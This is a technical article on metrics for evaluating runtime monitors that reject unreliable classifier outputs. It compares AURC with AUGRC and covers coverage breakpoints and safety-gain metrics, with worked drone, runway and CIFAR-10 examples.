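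The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold. Some papers plot accuracy against the rejection rate instead, which shows the same information with both axes reversed. At full coverage, the risk is the classifier's ordinary error rate. A useful monitor lowers the risk as coverage falls, but the risk can still rise in places, because the monitor sometimes rejects a correct answer while accepting a mistake with a lower anomaly score.

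A hospital that automates 70% of its scans can read the selective risk at 70% coverage off the curve and quote it to patients whose diagnosis the monitor accepted. This risk is an estimate from test data, and guaranteeing a maximum risk in use takes further statistical work. Comparing monitors before choosing a coverage level requires some kind of average over the curve.

### The area under the risk-coverage curve

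The most common average is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the mean selective risk over all coverage levels from 0 to 1. Lower is better. A monitor that ranks inputs at random has an AURC equal to the classifier's error rate.

Even perfect ranking does not bring AURC to zero, because the system must accept the classifier's mistakes as coverage approaches 1. With accuracy a, the lowest possible AURC is 1 − a + a·ln a, or about 0.0013 for an accuracy of 95%. Excess AURC subtracts this minimum from the measured value and is meant to reflect only the quality of the ranking, not the classifier's accuracy.

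Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC gives far too much weight to a few confident mistakes. In the invented example below, two systems each give ten answers, sorted by anomaly score from lowest to highest. Each row adds one more accepted answer.

| Coverage | System A adds | Selective risk of A | System B adds | Selective risk of B |
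|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | mistake | 100% | correct | 0% |
| 20% | correct | 50% | correct | 0% |
| 30% | correct | 33% | correct | 0% |
| 40% | correct | 25% | mistake | 25% |
| 50% | correct | 20% | mistake | 40% |
| 60% | correct | 17% | correct | 33% |
| 70% | correct | 14% | mistake | 43% |
| 80% | correct | 12.5% | correct | 37.5% |
| 90% | mistake | 22% | mistake | 44% |
| 100% | mistake | 30% | correct | 40% |

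System A has the more accurate classifier (70% against 60%), the better ranking (a failure AUROC of 0.67 against 0.63) and the lower selective risk at every coverage from 50% upwards. Yet its AURC is 0.32, worse than B's 0.26. One mistake, at the top of A's list, accounts for 90% of its AURC, because it is the only answer accepted at 10% coverage, one of two at 20%, and so on. Excess AURC has the same problem, at 0.26 for A and 0.15 for B. Traub and colleagues add that other researchers have shown that excess AURC still depends on the classifier's accuracy, which it was meant to correct for.

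In a sample of N answers, a mistake at position k in such a list adds

(1/N) · (1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/N)

to AURC. For large samples, Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, derive the equivalent weight −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of inputs that rank as less confident than the mistake. A mistake in the middle of the ranking has a weight of 0.69. At the boundary of the most confident 1%, the weight is 4.6, and it grows without limit towards the top.

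Traub and colleagues compared two systems on CIFAR-10 and found that the one with lower accuracy and worse ranking had the better AURC. Its score came from running a network repeatedly with some of its units randomly switched off and measuring how spread out the predictions were. The other system used Deep Gamblers, a method that trains a network to abstain on uncertain inputs. Four confident mistakes, out of 446 in total, produced the first four peaks in the Deep Gamblers curve. The most confident mistakes of both systems included ambiguous pictures and wrong labels, so AURC may penalise a system heavily for errors in the test data.

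Confident mistakes deserve more weight than mistakes the monitor almost rejects, because hardly any threshold catches them. AURC does give them more weight, but that weight comes mainly from coverage levels near zero, where the system rejects nearly everything. Few systems would run at those levels. A laboratory that automates only the clearest 10% of its scans would do better to use the selective risk at 10% coverage than AURC, which averages over the whole curve.

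### Counting silent failures among all inputs

Traub and colleagues trace the problem to the denominator of selective risk. The denominator shrinks with coverage, so one mistake counts for more and more. They propose the generalized risk, which divides by the number of all inputs:

generalized risk = wrong answers accepted / all inputs = selective risk × coverage

Selective risk is the chance that an answer is wrong given that the monitor accepted it, which is what a patient with an accepted diagnosis wants to know. Generalized risk is the chance that an incoming input will lead to a silent failure, meaning a wrong answer that the monitor accepts, and is more useful to a hospital for planning. Rejecting more inputs never raises generalized risk, and rejecting a mistake always lowers it. Even rejecting 20% of inputs at random lowers it by a fifth, so a low generalized risk at one threshold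 is only a good result if coverage is also acceptable.

AUGRC is the average of the generalized risk over all coverage levels. For the ten answers in the table, it is 0.13 for system A and 0.19 for system B, so the better system now has the better value. A mistake's weight is G, the share of inputs with lower confidence. This weight is 0.5 in the middle of the ranking and 0.99 at the boundary of the top 1%, a ratio of about two, compared with almost seven for AURC.

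AUGRC depends only on the classifier's accuracy and the monitor's failure AUROC. To see why, draw two inputs at random and set the threshold at the anomaly score of one of them. Because that input is random, every coverage level is equally likely. AUGRC is then the probability that the other input is a silent failure, meaning that its answer is wrong and its score is below the threshold. With acc for the accuracy, there are two ways for this to happen:

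1. Both answers are wrong, which has a probability of (1 − acc)². In half of these cases, the input we are checking has the lower score. This contributes ½(1 − acc)².
2. The input we are checking has a wrong answer and the one that sets the threshold has a correct answer, which has a probability of (1 − acc) · acc. The wrong answer must also have the lower anomaly score. The failure AUROC is the probability of the opposite order, so this contributes (1 − failure AUROC) · acc · (1 − acc).

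Adding the two gives the formula of Traub and colleagues:

AUGRC = (1 − failure AUROC) · acc · (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)²

They also describe AUGRC in words, as the chance that two random inputs are both misclassified, or that only one is and it ranks as more confident than the other. That chance is twice the value of the formula, because either input may be the misclassified one. For tiny samples, the formula gives slightly less than the average over the list (0.115 instead of 0.13 for system A), since two draws from ten answers quite often land on the same one.

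The last term is what remains with perfect ranking. With random ranking, AUGRC is half the error rate, and its worst possible value is 0.5. The formula also shows that AUGRC improves whenever accuracy or failure AUROC improves and the other stays the same. Its rate of change with failure AUROC is −acc · (1 − acc), and its rate of change with accuracy is

−[acc · (1 − failure AUROC) + failure AUROC · (1 − acc)]

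Neither can be positive. Traub and colleagues found that other summary metrics lack this property. Failure AUROC doesn't measure how many mistakes the classifier makes. If the ranking is perfect, F1-AUC gets worse as accuracy rises above about 56%.

### Three checkpoints of one classifier

AUGRC combines accuracy and ranking, so it can be used to compare checkpoints when accuracy improves but ranking worsens, or the reverse. The table shows three hypothetical checkpoints of the same classifier.

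| Checkpoint | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | Part due to ranking | Part that perfect ranking would leave | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.0096 | 0.0098 | 0.0194 |
| Middle | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.0057 | 0.0013 | 0.0070 |
| Late | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.0095 | 0.0013 | 0.0108 |

From the early to the middle checkpoint, the monitor gets worse at telling the classifier's mistakes from its correct answers, but the system as a whole improves. Averaged over coverage levels, silent failures fall from about 194 to 70 in every 10,000 inputs, because the classifier makes far fewer mistakes. Someone who watched only the failure AUROC would have stopped training too early. At an accuracy of 95%, the system would still be better than at the early checkpoint as long as the failure AUROC stayed above 0.62.

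From the middle to the late checkpoint, the ranking deteriorates further and silent failures rise to about 108 in 10,000. Accuracy stays the same, so tracking it alone would miss both changes.

At the middle checkpoint, one more percentage point of accuracy would lower AUGRC by about 0.0016, roughly three times the reduction of about 0.0005 from one more point of failure AUROC. This ratio applies to AUGRC's average over coverage levels and may differ for a system with a fixed coverage.

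Suppose that at the early checkpoint 84% of the correct answers score below every mistake, and the remaining correct answers mix randomly with the mistakes. This gives the failure AUROC of 0.92, and the system could cover 70% of inputs without error. Suppose also that at the middle checkpoint 76% of the mistakes score above every correct answer, and the remaining mistakes mix randomly with the correct answers. This gives 0.88, but at 70% coverage about 1.2% of the accepted answers are wrong. A designer who needs 70% coverage should choose the early checkpoint despite its higher AUGRC.

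### How much the choice of metric changes

Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores by AURC and by AUGRC on six datasets, which included house numbers, small photographs, wildlife pictures and tissue slides. They resampled each test set 500 times to check that the rankings were stable. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the three best scores on five of the six datasets. On the original CIFAR-10 test images, for example, the Deep Gamblers score moved from eighth place to third.

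These changes show that the choice of metric matters in practice, but not which metric is right. The argument for AUGRC is based on how it weights mistakes and on cases such as the CIFAR-10 pair, in which AURC gives a better score to the system that is worse in both accuracy and ranking. The differences between good methods can also be small. On CIFAR-10, the softmax baseline had an AUGRC of 0.0049 and the best methods had 0.0041. No method beat the baseline consistently across all the experiments.

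Zhou and colleagues mention the objection to AURC without disputing it, and study how well the AURC of a finite sample approximates the value for the whole population. Their main estimator replaces the weight −ln(1 − G) with a sum of the kind shown above for N answers. The estimated weights are biased in general, but the error of the resulting AURC shrinks roughly in proportion to √(ln n / n) as the number of test inputs, n, grows.

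The largest weights are also the least certain. Under Zhou and colleagues' formula, the expected squared error in the most confident input's weight approaches π²/6, or about 1.6, as the sample grows, rather than zero. In a sample of 100, that input has a weight of 5.2 with a typical error of about 1.3. One or two errors among the most confident answers can therefore change AURC considerably on a small test set. AUGRC is less sensitive to such errors because its weights never exceed 1.

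Zhou and colleagues also compared their estimators with SELE, a simpler substitute for AURC that Franc, Prusa and Voracek proposed in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2023). In tests on images and product reviews, in batches of 8 to 1,024 inputs, SELE tended to underestimate AURC and did not reliably become more accurate with more data. It was still useful as a training objective. Fine-tuning a small network on CIFAR-10 with SELE gave an AURC of 0.0447, the same as with the new estimator and lower than the 0.0497 from the usual cross-entropy loss.

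### Coverage breakpoints when half the inputs are outliers

The metrics so far apply to any stream of inputs, provided someone has decided which answers count as wrong. Henriksson and colleagues mix inliers with outliers and count every answer on an outlier as an error. If a classifier is right on 95% of inliers and half of the inputs are outliers, accepting everything gives an accuracy of 47.5%. The researchers then measure how much coverage the system must give up to repair this. They use three coverage breakpoints:

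| Metric | Largest coverage at which | Upper limit with equal numbers of inliers and outliers |
|---|---|---|
| CBPL, coverage breakpoint at performance level | accuracy on accepted inputs is back to the classifier's accuracy on inliers alone | 50% |
| Cov10, coverage at 10% error | selective risk is at most 10% | accuracy / 1.8 |
| CBFAD, coverage breakpoint at full anomaly detection | the monitor accepts no outlier | 50% |

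CBFAD depends only on the outlier with the lowest anomaly score. In the earlier list of ten images, that outlier scored 0.15 and only one inlier scored lower, so CBFAD is 10%. In 2019, Henriksson and colleagues reported a CBFAD of zero for the softmax monitor on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. They dropped the metric from their next study because the two datasets share some classes, which makes it unreasonable to aim to separate them completely.

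The 50% limit on CBPL follows from counting correct answers. Let the test contain n inliers and n outliers, and let a be the classifier's accuracy on the inliers.

1. Every answer on an outlier counts as wrong, so there are only a·n correct answers in the whole test.
2. At coverage c, the system accepts 2n·c inputs.
3. If the accuracy on these inputs is back to a, then a·2n·c of them have correct answers.
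4. The system can't accept more correct answers than exist, so a·2n·c ≤ a·n, and therefore c ≤ ½.

The system reaches a CBPL of 50% only if it accepts every correct answer. It can accept some outliers in place of inliers that the classifier gets wrong. If the test has unequal numbers of inliers and outliers, CBPL can't exceed the share of inliers, for the same reason.

In their 2022 paper, Henriksson and colleagues report a CBPL as high as 52.9%, and a Cov10 of 56.96% where even a perfect classifier could reach only 55.6%. At least one of the conditions in the proof must therefore have failed in those calculations. They interpret a CBPL above 50% as a sign that the monitor has rejected some misclassified inliers along with the outliers, but that cannot be the explanation, because rejecting inliers as well as all the outliers would leave less than half of the inputs.

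The target accuracy may also cause confusion. In their first study of how monitors change with training, presented in 2019, Henriksson and colleagues described it as the accuracy "during training", whereas the 2022 paper uses the accuracy on the test set. Using accuracy on the training data would normally raise the target and lower the coverage.

### Why CBPL penalises an accurate classifier

A classifier with 86% accuracy returns to that accuracy when 14% of the accepted answers are wrong. For a classifier with 95% accuracy, only 5% of the accepted answers may be wrong, so its monitor must be stricter with the same outliers. If a classifier is right on every inlier, its monitor must reject every outlier, and CBPL becomes the same as CBFAD.

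The effect appears even if the monitor's ability to detect outliers stays the same. Suppose a monitor rejects all misclassified inliers, and accepts a share s⁶ of the outliers when it accepts a share s of the correctly classified inliers. Its AUROC for separating correctly classified inliers from outliers is 6/7, or 0.857. With n inliers, n outliers and a classifier whose accuracy on inliers is a, the monitor accepts a·s·n correct answers and s⁶·n wrong ones. For CBPL, wrong answers must make up 1 − a of the accepted total, which gives s = (1 − a)^(1/5) and a coverage of s/2. For Cov10, they must make up one tenth, which gives s = (a/9)^(1/5) and a coverage of a·s/1.8.

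| Accuracy on inliers | CBPL | Cov10 |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | 33.7% | 29.9% |
| 95% | 27.5% | 33.7% |

The more accurate classifier has the lower CBPL, even though its monitor is equally good. Its Cov10 is higher because both classifiers are allowed the same error rate, so each additional correct answer lets the monitor accept more inputs. Henriksson and colleagues proposed Cov10 in 2022 because it seemed counterintuitive to them to penalise a classifier for performing well. A falling CBPL during training is therefore not evidence that the monitor is getting worse.

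Cov10 still depends on an arbitrary error limit and on the mix of inputs. With one outlier in 1,000 inputs and 95% accuracy on inliers, accepting everything gives an error rate of about 5.1%, so Cov10 is 100% for any monitor, including one that assigns scores at random.

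## Measuring what the monitor does for the whole system

A monitor can separate outliers from inliers perfectly and still add little safety, because it accepts the classifier's mistakes on inliers and discards correct answers on outliers. To find out how much a monitor helps, an engineer has to compare the system with and without it.

### What a perfect outlier detector misses

Guérin and colleagues measured both effects by simulating a perfect outlier detector. They knew which test images were outliers, so they could reject exactly those and count the remaining mistakes. They ran 54 tests, using three collections of inlier images, nine sets of outliers for each collection, and two networks. The outliers were images of unknown classes, images that were blurred, pixelated or changed in brightness, and images altered by an attack program.

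With unknown classes as outliers, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's mistakes in the median test. With the other kinds of outlier, it missed a larger share and also rejected many correct answers. For instance, the CIFAR-10 network from the earlier brightness example was right on 55.2% of the brightened images at the brightness setting used in these tests. It makes 630 mistakes on 10,000 original images and 4,480 on 10,000 brightened ones. A perfect outlier detector rejects all the brightened images, so it catches 4,480 of the 5,110 mistakes, or 88%, but also discards 5,520 correct answers.

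These shares depend on how many outliers the test contains. If one input in 1,000 belongs to an unknown class and the classifier gets 5% of the inliers wrong, it makes about 50 mistakes on inliers for every one on an outlier. A perfect outlier detector would then catch only about 2% of the mistakes.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors on all 54 tests. Outside-the-Box, a monitor that rejects inputs whose internal features fall outside the ranges seen in training, clearly caught the largest share of mistakes, but it was not the best at catching outliers.

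The choice of target also affects how engineers should build a monitor. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and these images stretched the ranges that Outside-the-Box treats as normal. Leaving out misclassified training images raised the average share of mistakes caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in precision.

### The case for outlier detection

*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) agrees with Guérin and colleagues that monitors should target mistakes. The opposing view is based on what a test can establish. *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019) states that a classifier can be trusted only on inputs from its training distribution. If a classifier makes no mistake on 300 randomly chosen test inputs, one can be 95% confident that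 its error rate on inputs of that kind is below 1%. The test provides no such limit for other kinds of input, and nobody can sample a classifier's mistakes in unforeseen conditions.

*A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) separates the decision to reject an input from the classifier's predictions. The monitor rejects an input from outside the source distribution because the classifier's output "may not be reliable", so a rejected answer is not necessarily wrong. The ability to detect unforeseen outliers is hard to test, and the paper partly addresses this by tuning a monitor on one outlier collection and testing it on another.

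A correct answer on an outlier may also be luck. A classifier with ten classes that guesses on unrecognisable images is right about one time in ten. If the monitor is scored on catching mistakes, rejecting one of these lucky answers counts as a false rejection, even though the next such answer will probably be wrong. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* recommends discarding even a confident prediction if the internal features that should support it are absent. Luck can't explain the 80% accuracy on mildly brightened images, though, and a monitor that rejects all of them discards many useful answers.

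Even if outliers are the right target, the usual monitors may be poor at finding them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier has no reason to learn features it doesn't need for telling its own classes apart. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A monitor based on distances between internal features had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance, because dogs and cats produced nearly the same features. The case for outlier detection therefore supports a separate monitor that examines the input more than one that uses the classifier's features, although Li and colleagues find that separate monitors have limits too.

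The two sides partly agree. Guérin and colleagues recommend including outliers in the tests, as long as the score counts mistakes. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) treats outliers and classification errors as parts of one decision problem. Counting mistakes is the more direct measure for inputs that engineers can collect and label. Rejecting outliers is a precaution for conditions that no test covers, and its drawback is the number of good answers lost.

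### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin and colleagues proposed three metrics that put the benefit and the price side by side. They compare the classifier alone, the classifier with its monitor, and an ideal classifier that is always right. Each input x has a safety return S(x), which adds up how safe the situations after the system's response are, and a mission return M(x), which adds up progress on the task. With E for the average over all inputs,

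safety gain = E[S_monitored − S_alone]

residual hazard = E[S_ideal − S_monitored]

availability cost = E[M_alone − M_monitored]

Adding the first two cancels S_monitored:

safety gain + residual hazard = E[S_ideal − S_alone]

The right-hand side is the hazard of the classifier without a monitor, so a monitor with a safety gain of 0.05 may have removed nearly all of the hazard or very little, depending on the residual hazard. The gain is negative if the monitor makes the system more dangerous.

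For a classifier, the simplest version scores each answer as 0 or 1. The safety return is 0 if the monitor accepts a wrong answer and 1 otherwise, and the mission return is 0 if it rejects a correct answer and 1 otherwise. Suppose a classifier gets 60 of 1,000 images wrong, and its monitor rejects 45 of those wrong answers and 80 correct ones.

| Metric | Count | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard without the monitor | 60 mistakes | 0.060 |
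| Safety gain | 45 mistakes rejected | 0.045 |
| Residual hazard | 15 mistakes accepted | 0.015 |
| Availability cost | 80 correct answers rejected | 0.080 |

In this version, the safety gain is the classifier's error rate times the monitor's TPR, and the availability cost is the classifier's accuracy times the monitor's FPR. The residual hazard is the rate of silent failures among all inputs. AUGRC is the average of this rate over coverage levels.

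The safety gain can never exceed the classifier's error rate, so it may fall during training even as the monitor improves. If a later checkpoint makes 30 mistakes and the monitor rejects 27, the TPR rises from 75% to 90% and the residual hazard falls from 0.015 to 0.003, but the safety gain falls from 0.045 to 0.027. Residual hazard and availability cost, used together, are more useful for comparing checkpoints.

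### A drone that has to land in a city

Counting answers is misleading if a false rejection is itself dangerous. Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022), in *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*, studied a drone that must find a landing place after a failure:

1. A network labels every pixel of a camera picture as road, building, tree and so on.
2. The system finds areas free of roads, cars and buildings, and ranks them by how safe they appear.
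3. The monitor checks the best area. If it rejects that area, it checks the next one.
4. If it rejects every area, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is.

The network first analyzes a lower-resolution image to save time. The basic monitor then reruns the network at full resolution on the surroundings of each proposed area. An optional uncertainty check also rejects areas where the network's output doesn't clearly favor a safe or an unsafe label. A further addition repeats the analysis ten times with random parts of the network switched off.

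The experiment used 70 pictures, both unaltered and with five simulated faults. Each chosen area had a true hazard of 1 if it contained anything forbidden and at most 0.5 otherwise. The monitor's safety gain is the average reduction in this hazard.

| Pictures | Monitor | Unsafe areas rejected | Safe areas rejected | Safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | basic | 81.6% | 10.5% | 0.144 |
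| Unaltered | with both additions | 91.2% | 20.9% | 0.132 |
| Shifted pixels | basic | 69.5% | 14.1% | 0.134 |
| Shifted pixels | with both additions | 82.1% | 26.7% | 0.053 |
| Motion blur | basic | 94.1% | 50.5% | 0.026 |
| Changed brightness | basic | 86.3% | 16.5% | 0.144 |
| Changed brightness | with uncertainty check | 93.0% | 25.1% | 0.164 |

With shifted pixels, the stricter monitor caught more unsafe areas than the basic one but added less than half as much safety. Each time it rejected a safe area, the drone had to use a lower-ranked one or drop by parachute onto whatever was below. Under motion blur, the basic monitor rejected 94% of unsafe areas but added almost no safety, because it also rejected half of the safe ones. The exception was brightness, where the uncertainty check helped. The 0.012 difference on unaltered pictures could easily be chance, since over 70 pictures it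 amounts to less than one landing on a road instead of a harmless spot.

In their paper on the three metrics, Guerin and colleagues evaluated the basic monitor in two ways. For individual areas, its safety gain was 0.805 and its residual hazard was 0.195. For the landing place the drone finally chose, the values were 0.108 and 0.212. The two gains are on different scales, because 0.805 is the share of unsafe areas the monitor rejected, averaged over the six conditions of the drone study. On a common scale, the monitor rejected about 80% of the unsafe areas but removed only 34% of the landing hazard (0.108 of 0.320).

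The same paper describes a simulated car with a pedestrian detector. A person steps out from between parked cars, and the monitor triggers an emergency stop if the image contrast is too low or the detections are inconsistent from one frame to the next. Over 53 runs, the safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost were 0.187, 0.060 and 0.065 when based on detector errors, and 0.075, 0.075 and 0.800 when based on accidents and driving time. The monitor prevented half of the accidents, about four out of eight, but the car lost 80% of its availability. In this simulation the car never restarts after an emergency stop, so one false alarm can keep it stopped for the rest of the run. A car that could resume driving would lose less availability.

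### Three monitors for a runway detector

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* applies the metrics to a network that locates the runway in pictures taken during landing. The researchers trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They counted the network as wrong on an image if it missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or reported one that was not there.

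They ran three monitors in series. The operating-conditions monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angles are within the range of a normal approach. The outlier monitor compares the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges with those of the training images. The model-based monitor compares the network's logits with those of correct detections in training. The last column below is calculated from the published values.

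| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share of rejected images that were mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | – |
| Operating conditions | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% |
| Outlier | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% |
| Model-based | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% |
| Operating conditions and model-based | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% |

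Together, the monitors rejected 41% of all images and 48% of the mistakes, at an availability cost of 0.311. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught 41% of the mistakes. The error rate among accepted images fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. The monitors' gains nearly add up, which the study takes as evidence that they complement each other, but monitors that reject different images at random would show much the same pattern. On these images, only the model-based monitor was clearly better than chance at finding mistakes.

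The results changed when the researchers corrupted the test images with brightness changes, two kinds of blur, fog and noise, each at three strengths. Under the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images. The outlier monitor rejected every image, so its residual hazard was zero and its availability cost was 0.184. The model-based monitor had a safety gain of 0.047, which means it missed 94% of the network's mistakes. This monitor depends on the network's internal values, which the noise also disturbs.

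This supports the precautionary case for outlier detection, with two qualifications. In medium fog the network was still right on 74% of images, but the outlier monitor rejected 79% of them, an availability cost of 0.587. Under medium frosted blur, which barely affected the four image properties, the monitor caught only 0.060 of the 0.386 hazard. The study recommends using the outlier monitor first and the model-based monitor on the images it accepts, but concludes that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

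### What the metrics require

The three metrics depend on how well the returns are defined, and researchers define them differently for each application. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) defines its own safety and mission returns for a driving monitor. Xie, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Online Safety Analysis for LLMs*, use the same formulas for language models, where an unsafe output may be a false statement, an insult or a program that fails its tests. A safety gain of 0.1 therefore means something different in each of these cases.

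Each mistake needs a severity. In an example from Guerin and colleagues, a road-sign classifier that reads "speed limit 30" as "speed limit 20" makes a less serious mistake than one that reads a stop sign as "speed limit 30". Suppose that 10 of the 60 mistakes in the counting example carry ten units of hazard each and the other 50 carry one unit each, for a total of 150. If the 45 mistakes that the monitor rejects include only two serious ones, it removes 63 units, or 42% of the hazard. A monitor that rejects only 30 mistakes, including all ten serious ones, removes 120 units, or 80%.

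Each rejection needs a cost, which depends on the fallback. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that a self-driving car on a highway cannot pause its perception while the images are unfamiliar. If a mistake costs w times as much as a false rejection, the total cost per image is

w · residual hazard + availability cost

For the runway detector, the best choice of monitors changes with w:

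| Monitors | Total cost at w = 1 | Total cost at w = 3 | Total cost at w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | **0.202** | 0.606 | 2.020 |
| Model-based | 0.228 | **0.552** | 1.686 |
| All three | 0.416 | 0.626 | **1.361** |

At w = 3, using the model-based monitor alone is best, and using all three monitors is worse than using none. At w = 10, using all three is best. The formula assigns no penalty to a justified rejection. If the fallback instead carries the same penalty after every rejection, each value of w at which two options are equally good rises by exactly one.

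A comparison of monitors should always include the option of using none. Guerin and colleagues tested two monitors for a CIFAR-10 classifier on original and brightened images. One used features from a separate autoencoder and had a safety gain of 0.184 and an availability cost of 0.304. The other used the classifier's own features and had a safety gain of 0.074 and an availability cost of 0.154. The autoencoder monitor is better than the other if w, the weight on safety gain, is above about 1.4, but using no monitor is better than using either until w reaches about 1.7.

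The test also needs a realistic mix of inputs. In the runway study, suppose w is 5 and some images have the strongest noise while the rest are normal. The model-based monitor has the lower total cost if fewer than about 2% of the images are noisy, and the outlier monitor does if more are. An engineer who knows only that such noise is rare can't tell from these results which monitor to install.

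## Experiments that tested monitors every ten epochs

The claim that a monitor improves with its classifier, and gets worse once the classifier overfits, comes from two studies by Henriksson and colleagues. They presented the first at a conference in 2019 and published an extended version in a journal in February 2021. The free online copies are dated 2021 and 2022. In his doctoral thesis, *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (2023), Henriksson traces the idea to the group's earlier work on metrics, during which they noticed that overfitting affected outlier detection.

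Both studies trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and saved a checkpoint every ten epochs. At each checkpoint, they measured how well the monitors separated CIFAR-10 test images from outliers.

### Six training runs and one set of outliers

The first study used two networks: VGG16, which has 16 layers in a row, and DenseNet, which has blocks of densely interconnected layers. Henriksson and colleagues trained each network three times, for 300 epochs each time:

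1. The plain run used the original images and a fixed learning rate of 0.01.
2. The augmented run kept that rate but added noise to the training images or rotated, shifted or cropped them, which usually reduces overfitting.
3. The variable-rate run also used altered images. Its learning rate started at 0.1, dropped to 0.01 after 100 epochs and changed again after 200.

The outliers were 10,000 images from Tiny ImageNet, and the monitors were the softmax baseline and OpenMax. The table shows the results for the checkpoint with the highest test accuracy in each run.

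| Network | Training run | Best epoch | Accuracy | Softmax AUROC | OpenMax AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | plain | 291 | 86.1% | 0.805 | 0.808 |
| VGG16 | augmented | 293 | 91.2% | 0.845 | 0.853 |
| VGG16 | variable rate | 291 | 92.0% | 0.814 | 0.840 |
| DenseNet | plain | 297 | 89.8% | 0.824 | 0.833 |
| DenseNet | augmented | 298 | 93.1% | 0.848 | 0.856 |
| DenseNet | variable rate | 284 | 94.6% | 0.875 | 0.860 |

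On DenseNet, both monitors improve each time the accuracy does. On VGG16, both improve from the plain run to the augmented run and then get worse in the variable-rate run, although that run has the highest accuracy.

Each row comes from a separate training run, so the table compares training methods and doesn't show how a monitor changes while a single classifier trains. In the DenseNet rows, better training methods produced both a more accurate classifier and a better monitor.

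The evidence for that comes from scatter plots of AUROC against accuracy, with one point for each combination of checkpoint and monitor. Each run produced about 31 checkpoints, so each network's plot should contain about 186 points. In the version Henriksson reprints, the axes for VGG16 run from about 75% to 93% accuracy and from about 0.70 to 0.88 AUROC. If the trend spans both axes, AUROC changes by about 0.01 for each percentage point of accuracy.

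Henriksson and colleagues call the relationship almost linear, but they give no correlation coefficient or fitted line. They also point out that results vary among checkpoints with similar accuracy, such as those around 90%. OpenMax did better than the softmax monitor at most checkpoints.

### Four networks and three sets of outliers

For the extended study, Henriksson and colleagues trained VGG16, DenseNet-121 and two wide residual networks of different depths, WRN-28 and WRN-40. A residual network adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output. All four networks trained for 200 epochs with the same settings, including altered images and a falling learning rate. Checkpoints every ten epochs gave 21 per network.

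The researchers added ODIN as a third monitor and used two more sets of outliers, the SVHN house numbers and images of random noise. Each set contained 10,000 images. The table gives the AUROC in percent for each network's most accurate checkpoint.

| Network | Monitor | Tiny ImageNet | SVHN | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | softmax | 84.9 | 89.3 | 33.0 |
| VGG16 | OpenMax | 83.5 | 85.4 | 6.0 |
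| VGG16 | ODIN | 86.5 | 88.2 | 5.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | softmax | 86.7 | 95.3 | 99.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | OpenMax | 84.8 | 93.2 | 95.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | ODIN | 87.4 | 97.2 | 95.5 |
| WRN-28 | softmax | 87.6 | 88.8 | 97.7 |
| WRN-28 | OpenMax | 87.5 | 84.4 | 95.6 |
| WRN-28 | ODIN | 89.1 | 83.5 | 99.8 |
| WRN-40 | softmax | 86.5 | 89.5 | 83.8 |
| WRN-40 | OpenMax | 85.4 | 86.5 | 87.5 |
| WRN-40 | ODIN | 87.8 | 89.4 | 83.5 |

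The two wide residual networks were slightly more accurate than DenseNet-121, but the researchers judged DenseNet-121 to have the best monitors overall. The ranking of monitor and network combinations also depended on the outliers. ODIN on WRN-28 had the highest AUROC for Tiny ImageNet and for noise, but the lowest for SVHN.

The near-linear trend over checkpoints appeared again with Tiny ImageNet. With SVHN, Henriksson and colleagues found no clear line. Monitors on inaccurate networks ranged from poor to good, but the lowest AUROC at a given accuracy rose as the networks became more accurate. With noise, the points showed no clear trend.

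The results for noise were probably scattered because the networks responded to noise very differently from one checkpoint to the next. The researchers suggest that generating new noise images for the experiments, instead of keeping one fixed set, caused the scatter, but this can explain very little of it. With 10,000 images in each group, the standard error of an AUROC is at most half a percentage point, so a fresh set of noise images should give almost the same value.

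The two studies also differ on which monitor is better. OpenMax beat the softmax monitor at most checkpoints in the first study, but in only one of twelve comparisons at the best checkpoints of the extended study. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, found similar reversals. They tested monitors on 16 pairs of inlier and outlier collections, and none was consistently best. A monitor based on distances between internal features beat ODIN on 12 of the 16 pairs when the classifier trained on all the data, but on only 3 when it trained on a tenth of it. A trend measured with one monitor and one set of outliers may therefore not apply to others.

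### Equally accurate classifiers with different monitor performance

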